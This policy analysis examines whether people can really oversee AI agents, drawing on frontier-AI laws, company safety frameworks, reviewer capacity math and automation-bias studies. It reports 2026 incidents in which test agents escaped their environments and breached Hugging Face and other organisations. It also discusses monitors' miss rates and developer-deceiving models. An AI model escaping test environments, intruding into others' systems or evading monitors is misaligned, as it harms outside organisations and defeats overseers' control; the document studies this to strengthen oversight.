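California's frontier-AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on publication. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

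The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. One is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when the company decides whether to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". This is a weaker promise than the EU code's. The statute requires a California developer to describe and carry out the review, but a bad result blocks release only if the developer's own framework provides for that. The statute does not define "extensively", so a small internal trial may escape the review even if the model has access to sensitive systems.

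SB 53 uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without such oversight and thereby contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It treats unsupervised conduct as dangerous but does not require anyone to supervise the model. Californian legislators had earlier tried to require more. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the governor blocked a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required "kill switches and shutdown mechanisms", which SB 53 does not require.

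Under the law, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework that "two named engineers will approve every internal deployment" risks a penalty if only one does, whereas a promise of "appropriate oversight" is much harder to break. The penalty therefore makes precise promises more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against them.

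Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and $1 million is small for companies of this size. Publicity and employees may do more to make developers keep their promises. The law forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report violations if their job is to handle critical safety risks, and those employees are well placed to know whether a promised review took place.

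New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's list of subjects and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a little more detail, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

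The two states also differ on how often a developer must report risks from internal use of its models. Both require summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months by default. California lets the developer specify any other reasonable schedule in writing, while New York requires the regulator to agree to the change. Neither state makes the summaries public, so outsiders will learn little from them about whether staff can stop an internal agent.

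Both laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their concept of catastrophic risk, which therefore largely leaves out the Pentagon's lawful use of frontier models.

### What the reporting deadlines can do

Reporting duties are easy to check because they set numerical deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours from concluding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

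The European Commission's code sets the deadline by the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

These periods begin when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the AI Act itself, high-risk systems have separate deadlines of 15 days in general and two days for the most urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

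An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about 26,000 actions in 72 hours and about 130,000 in 15 days, so even the shortest reporting deadline comes too late to interrupt it. Reports are still useful because they can help a regulator spot a pattern, warn other companies or demand a fix before the same failure recurs. But the deadlines were never meant to stop the first incident, and a company should not count the reporting duty as supervision of the agent.

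Companies can also discover incidents late. Under the EU code, signatories are meant to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media, which is sensible but implies that people outside the company may notice the harm first. The reporting period starts later for a company with poor monitoring.

Many serious failures do not have to be reported under American state laws. If an agent deletes a hospital supplier's records and nobody is hurt, the incident is probably not "critical" under SB 53 unless the loss exceeds $1 billion. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code's list is broader, and its five-day reporting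 rule for breaches does not depend on injury.

### What the companies promise

The safety frameworks of the three leading American developers deal mostly with review before release or internal use. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, so the date of each version matters. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to the framework the law requires within 30 days, with a justification.

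OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that has reached its "High" capability threshold. For models that reach the "Critical" threshold, it also requires such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

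Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a "safety case" before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The September 2025 version of the framework extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

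Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies heavily on periodic public reports explaining why the company considers the risks of its models acceptable. Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to hold back more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did. It had published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025, so an assessor should check which document contains a promise before assuming the state can enforce it.

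These reviews can prevent harm that no later supervisor could, because a developer that finds a model too dangerous can decline to release it. But they leave the company to decide whether its own product is safe enough. The Pentagon's senior review is also internal, though the pay of the officials who conduct it does not come from the weapon's sales. None of these commitments requires a person to approve each command before a customer's agent runs it.

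Anthropic's most direct statement about oversight is in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. There, Anthropic asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which includes "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee" AI. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to resist correction. This is a promise about how Anthropic trains Claude, and it depends on human mechanisms that other people have to build and staff. The constitution again leaves "appropriate" undefined.

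The limits of these texts became relevant in late November 2026, when AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dario Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

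Amodei's distinction is sound, and it shows how little a buyer can learn from the argument. A society could keep every important political decision in human hands while letting millions of agents spend money and change software without approval. Altman supports human control, but in its framework OpenAI promises a review of the model and includes no approval step. Anthropic's reply describes how it trains Claude but does not specify who will be watching. Judging by their frameworks, the two companies make broadly the same kind of promise, though their leaders talk differently about the distant future. A customer who wants a person to approve each payment has to check the product's settings and the contract.

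### What carries over from weapons

The military standard assumes conditions that civilian AI often lacks. A weapon normally has a defined mission, and engineers can test whether it hits the right targets and avoids other objects. Its operators are trained, and a commander answers for the decision to use it. Even Horowitz's example of a missile that can't be called back after launch has a launch location, a target type and a few minutes of fuel.

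A general-purpose agent may have none of these bounds. A user can give it a one-sentence task and then an unrelated one later the same day. Nobody can list everything it should leave alone, because the list would include every file, account and person it might reach. The user may have had no training, and responsibility may be spread among the company that built the model, the company that turned it into a product and the customer who switched it on. "Appropriate human judgment" exercised by the developer before release would cover far less here, because the developer does not know what users will ask the agent to do.

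AI companies can reasonably answer that a firm can set narrow bounds when it deploys an agent, even though the underlying model is general. An online shop could let an agent handle only refunds below €50, for orders from the past month, during one shift, with no access to anything else. A named manager could authorise it after testing it on thousands of old refund requests. These limits are tighter than those on many weapons' missions. Software also allows safeguards that a missile does not. The shop can rehearse the task on copied records, hold each refund for an hour, and pay back a customer whom the agent wrongly refused.

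The answer works for an agent deployed in that way, but it means the deployer, rather than the developer, has to make the important promise. A developer's framework can't show that a particular shop has set a €50 limit. Article 14 reflects this division by allowing providers to build oversight measures into a high-risk system or to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. An assessor should therefore ask for both lists and check that every necessary measure is on at least one of them.

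The argument is weaker when an agent is useful because it can act freely. A business that wants an agent to "fix whatever is slowing down our systems" cannot limit it narrowly, because the work requires broad access. Writing a limit down also does not enforce it. If the shop's agent has been told to stay below €50 but holds a password that allows refunds of any size, only its training keeps it within the limit. To enforce the limit, the shop has to give the agent an account that cannot issue larger refunds.

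Several parts of the Pentagon directive would work well for such deployments. For the shop, its rule on time and area would mean limits on the refund amount, the age of the orders and the length of the shift, and the agent would have to stop at 6 p.m. unless the manager extended its permission. The directive also requires a new review after a substantial change. Similarly, signatories to the EU code must update their risk report if a model gains new tools or its uses change materially. A deployer could apply the same rule when it gives the refund agent access to the customer database.

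The directive's central phrase transfers least well to frontier-AI oversight. A commander's single decision can count as judgment over a whole mission because the mission, the weapon and the targets limit what can follow. When someone approves a general agent for general purposes, no such limits apply, so they have judged very little about what the agent will do.

### The promises side by side

"Large developers" are those above the $500 million revenue threshold in the two state laws. The final column covers penalties for breaking the promise itself and excludes lawsuits by people who suffer harm.

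| Text | Promise | Duty-holder | Timing | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Live monitoring: people are able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Providers design it; deployers assign the overseers | During use; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies |
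| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Approval: two people confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions for police and border uses | Providers design for it; deployers carry it out | Before anyone acts on the match; applies from 2 December 2027 | As above |
| EU code, Measure 4.2 | Review: proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable | Signatories | Before further development, release or use | No fine under the code itself; the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act's underlying duties |
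| EU code, Measure 9.3 | Reporting of serious incidents | Signatories | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | As above |
| SB 53, framework | Review: publish and follow a framework covering release and extensive internal use | Large developers | In force; framework reviewed at least yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, incidents | Reporting of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million, but only for large developers |
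| RAISE Act | Review and reporting, on similar terms | Large developers for the framework; all frontier developers for incidents | From 1 January 2027; 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but only for large developers |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic safety frameworks | Review of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The company | Mostly before release, and for some models before internal use or through periodic reports | State penalties if the promise is part of the company's legal framework; otherwise mainly loss of reputation |
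| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Training: the model does not undermine human oversight | Anthropic, which trains the model | No human act, so no deadline | No specific penalty, unless a related public statement is materially misleading under state law |

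## Calculating whether a person can step in before harm is done

Approval and live monitoring protect people only if reviewers can act before the harm becomes permanent and there are enough of them to see the actions that matter. A company can meet neither condition and still truthfully claim that a human oversees its agents.

When an action needs approval, a slow reviewer delays it, which does no damage unless waiting is itself dangerous, as it would be if a Phalanx gun needed approval to fire at an incoming missile. Under live monitoring, damage can build up while people work out what is happening.

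### The time condition

Intervention time runs from the start of a problem until a person's response takes effect. It has five parts, which together must take less than the time to irreversible harm:

detection + alert + understanding + decision + effect < time to irreversible harm

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software starts deleting customer records by mistake. For 15 minutes the company can restore them from a backup, but then the backup copies the deletions too. The times in this table are illustrative.

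| Stage | What has to happen | Tuesday afternoon | Sunday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor registers an unusual number of deletions | 3 min | 3 min |
| Alert | An engineer receives the message and reads it | 1 min | 10 min |
| Understanding | The engineer works out that the agent is the cause | 5 min | 8 min |
| Decision | Someone with authority agrees to stop the agent | 2 min | 6 min |
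| Effect | The agent halts | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | | 12 min | 28 min |

The engineer stops the agent with three minutes to spare on Tuesday, but on Sunday the backup becomes useless before the engineer has found the cause.

The Sunday result would not show up in an average. If one incident in ten happens at such a time, the average response takes 13.6 minutes, which is within the limit, but the company still permanently loses records in a tenth of incidents.

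Separate targets for each stage can also mislead. If delays are independent, a team that meets its target at each of the five stages 95% of the time will meet all five only 77% of the time. In practice, delays often coincide because having few staff on a given night slows several stages at once, which makes the worst cases very slow.

An assessor should ask for the slowest response times as well as the average, preferably from unannounced drills that include nights and weekends, and compare them with the shortest plausible time to harm. Response times must be measured from when the problem starts, because measuring from the alert omits detection, which can be the longest stage.

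Live monitoring cannot give a person time to step in when the harm is immediate, as when an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. Something has to block or hold the email before it is sent.

### The volume condition

The number of actions that reviewers can check in an hour is:

capacity = number of reviewers × 3,600 ÷ seconds per review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and each review takes 60 seconds. One reviewer can check 60 actions an hour, so checking them all requires 167 reviewers working at the same time. The company would need about 700 employees, each working 40 hours a week, to fill those posts day and night. Five reviewers can check 300 actions an hour, a review coverage of 3%.

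Now suppose that ten of the 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the five reviewers pick actions at random and spot 80% of the harmful ones they see. The chance that they catch any particular harmful action is 3% × 80%, or 2.4%. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.976 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 78%. They therefore have about a 22% chance of catching at least one. In general:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − coverage × share spotted)^(number of harmful actions)

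Catching one of the ten is an undemanding standard. If all ten come from the same fault, finding one may lead the reviewers to the rest, but if they are unrelated, the other nine will probably go unnoticed. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, the company would need 43 reviewers and 26% coverage. If only one action in the hour were harmful, even 167 reviewers would have only an 80% chance of catching it.

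The 80% figure may also be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its coding agent, reports that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in a test. At that rate, the five reviewers' chance of catching at least one of ten falls from 22% to 4%.

Faster reviews don't necessarily catch more harmful actions. If the five reviewers spent 10 seconds on each action instead of 60, their coverage would rise to 18%. But if haste meant they spotted only about 13% of the harmful actions they reviewed, down from 80%, they would catch no more than before.

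Choosing which actions to review can help much more. If software ranked the actions by risk and nine of the ten harmful ones were among the top 300, the same five reviewers would catch about seven. Their success would then depend on the ranking, which may miss an unfamiliar kind of failure. Keeping part of the sample random is sensible because reviewers can then find out what the ranking misses.

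### Queues near full load

If every action needs approval, coverage is 100%, and the remaining step is to calculate how long each action waits. The queue can be long when reviewers are busy 95% of the time, even though they may look efficient, because requests arrive irregularly and reviewers cannot use earlier idle time to handle a later burst.

A standard queueing model gives the average waits below. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that reviews vary in length around an average of 60 seconds. For a single reviewer, the average wait is 60 seconds × load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

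| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 min | 3 sec |
| 80% | 4 min | 33 sec |
| 90% | 9 min | 1.5 min |
| 95% | 19 min | 3.5 min |
| 99% | 99 min | about 20 min |

When requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the queue keeps growing. If five reviewers who can together handle 300 requests an hour receive 310, about 80 requests will be waiting after eight hours, and a new one will wait about 16 minutes.

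Alerts also queue for review, and the wait counts towards intervention time. A malfunctioning agent can set off many alerts at once, so the load may peak when speed matters most. A company with enough reviewers for an average hour can still fail the time condition, so an assessor should ask about the reviewers' workload in their busiest hour.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of software that sent share orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a faulty update made the software send millions of orders while processing only 212 from customers. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

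People could not have reviewed the trades individually. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, so at 60 seconds per review, keeping up would have taken about 89,000 reviewers.

The time condition failed at almost every stage. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

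When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading, and one attempted fix spread the faulty behaviour to seven more servers.

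Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not linked it to any control that would stop the orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic halt at the limit could have acted almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The staff had the power to intervene but tried to understand the problem before stopping the system. If they had disconnected it five minutes after the market opened, they would have avoided roughly eight-ninths of the unwanted positions, assuming these built up at a steady pace. Disconnecting would have had a downside, since the software handled at least 1% of US share trading, but managers could have weighed this beforehand and written a rule for when to disconnect. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the update could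 have prevented the whole event.

### When people learned of the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. The main organisation affected by OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives most of the July dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the two earlier warnings, and OpenAI's technical report gives the shutdown dates.

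| Date in 2026 | What people learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees early signs of the behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks, from a Saturday to a Monday |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and responded to an intrusion, without knowing whose agents caused it |
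| 19 July | Another internal alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models involved |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to identify its own agents as the cause. It had received an alert 11 days before that attack began, so the first failure was in understanding the alert or deciding how to respond, rather than in detection. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

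OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Stopping it took two days from detection, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI's tests also produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. One person spending 60 seconds on each event would need about 283 hours to read the log. Hugging Face used AI to analyse it in hours, and has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

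Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, so detecting the earliest had taken at least 12 weeks. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. No one at Anthropic intervened during the incidents, although one of the three models stopped by itself after identifying its target as real.

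OpenAI has since set itself the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule avoids Knight's mistake, because staff do not have to understand a problem before they stop it. But even if staff meet both limits, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, besides those it took before the monitor reacted.

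OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a judgment in hindsight, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue. Drills would be better evidence that people now respond differently.

The European Commission first responded in October, when its AI Office sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies.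 Formal investigations could open in December or January, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests, because it exempts research. Like the legal reporting deadlines, such an investigation comes too late to stop the incident.

### How long agents run and how often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It reports how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

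A 45-second turn gives a person little time to intervene, but they can soon inspect the result. In a 45-minute turn, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 270 actions. Only one turn in a thousand lasted that long, but that would still be thousands of turns out of millions. These figures are from early 2026, and by August Anthropic was describing agents that people could leave running for hours.

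As Claude Code users gained experience, they in effect moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, approving fewer individual actions and interrupting more often. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones.

Anthropic reasonably reads the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the figures don't show that users interrupted in time to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A better test would record how often an agent did something harmful and how long the user took to stop it.

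Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to foresee. The figures rely on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks that customers made elsewhere.

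### What can replace review of each action

A company that cannot review every action has several substitutes. Each gives people fewer decisions to make, and usually makes them earlier.

| Substitute | What people still decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | What the agent may reach, spend or change | The limits are too loose or out of date, or the agent can ignore them |
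| Approval only for irreversible steps | Whether each of those steps goes ahead | The system treats an irreversible step as reversible, or small steps add up to permanent harm |
| Automatic halt | The threshold, and whether to restart | The threshold measures the wrong thing, or stopping halfway causes damage |
| Delay | Whether to cancel the action before it takes effect | Nobody looks during the delay, or the work cannot wait |
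| Automated monitor that alerts people | Whether an alert is real and what to do | The monitor misses the problem, false alarms hide it, or nobody responds |

Limits set in advance work at any speed because no one has to react, but they need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance because someone must configure each new capability. People under time pressure may remove the limits instead. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

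Requiring approval only for irreversible steps saves the most reviewing. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the example of 10,000 actions an hour, that would be 80. At 60 seconds each, two reviewers would be busy two-thirds of the time checking them. If each action needed five minutes, seven reviewers would be busy 95% of the time, so eight or nine would be safer.

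That share will vary greatly between businesses. An agent that answers customers' emails may take an irreversible step every minute. Someone also has to decide which steps count as irreversible. An agent can delete either the original files or their backup without losing the data, but deleting both destroys it. The approval rule therefore has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones.

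Automatic halts suit fast harm that software can measure, such as money spent or records deleted. They work poorly for slow harm, because an agent that leaks one file a day may never reach the threshold. Frequent false halts also tempt staff to raise the threshold. OpenAI is developing a different kind of halt, a useful safeguard that would end a test if the people paged don't respond within a short time. Assessors should ask what happens in any alert system when nobody responds.

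Adding a delay gives people more time to prevent irreversible harm, so they don't have to respond faster. If the company in the first example kept its backups for 24 hours instead of 15 minutes, the engineer's 28-minute response on Sunday night would save the records. This may be cheaper than hiring a night shift. But a delay only helps if somebody learns of the problem before the delay ends. If every payment is held for an hour but no one checks the payments, a fraudulent one will still go through an hour later.

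Automated monitors can check every action, so the volume condition applies only to their alerts. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, it would flag about 109, and two people could check those within the hour. If they recognised 80% of the harmful actions among them, each harmful action would have a 71% chance of being caught, compared with 2.4% for five reviewers who sample at random. But only about one alert in 12 would be real, which could train people to dismiss alerts.

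The 89% comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones. The software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the 1,053 testers had stopped 13.6% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the rate may be lower for subtler failures. Even at 89%, if misses were independent, at least one of ten harmful actions would get through about 69% of the time.

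In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most of the time, then, the software decides, and the person exercises judgment by choosing the mode and its rules.

The timing of a monitor's check also matters. Auto mode checks an action before it runs. An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief Australia. If a session lasted 45 minutes, a harmful command in its first minute could go unexamined for more than an hour. Such a monitor can help people find and repair damage, but it meets the time condition only for harm that takes longer to become permanent than the delay before review.

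## Checking whether reviewers judge or only approve

Reviewers with the time and power to stop a harmful action may still approve it. They may trust the system too much, stop paying attention because it is nearly always right, or lose the skill to recognise a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It arises partly because looking for evidence takes effort, and a recommendation seems to make that effort unnecessary. People may then act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Teaching reviewers to distrust machines is not enough, since people can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in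 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 480 cases a day, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every two working days. Almost every check will find nothing, so it becomes tempting to stop checking. Better systems can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

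A reviewer who no longer does the task by hand becomes slower to notice an abnormal case and less able to work out the right answer. The system is most likely to need help with unusual cases, which are also the hardest for someone out of practice.

### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

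Automation bias was at most part of the reason a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found several contributory factors, including the failure of the equipment that identifies the aircraft to friendly forces. According to FlightGlobal, the British report also listed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. Brookings notes that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had few ways to check the system's classification against other information.

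False alarms were also a serious risk because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings cites a Pentagon task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have countered in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles and nine real ones. A crew that believed every report would have been wrong roughly four times in five.

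After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher would fire automatically. The missile hit the F-18 instead of the nonexistent target. A human was formally in the loop, because the system could not fire without the director's order, but the director did not realise that the order amounted to approval.

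Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. It had encouraged them to trust the system, cut their training after the 1991 Gulf War, and judged them on what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

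Pentagon rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he may see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, also concluded in 2005 that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should do more.

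The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

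People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little judgment of their own to rely on.

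The 2026 follow-up by Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

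The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered for the test and took it three years after the public did, and none of them faced a real attack or hours of monitoring. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds suggests it includes cases where people kept an answer the AI agreed with.

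Professional experience does not necessarily lead reviewers to reject discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. According to the Commission's summary, they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and human oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected their choices.

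An earlier conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that these professionals followed the AI in only 55% of cases, so they were not simply approving everything. However, their disagreement did not correct the AI's bias. In a University of Washington experiment reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants choosing among equally qualified job candidates also reproduced the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations.

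### When a person improves the result

The usual experiment compares people who have AI advice with people who don't. An assessor judging an overseer also needs to know how well the AI performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people using AI with both people alone and AI alone. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

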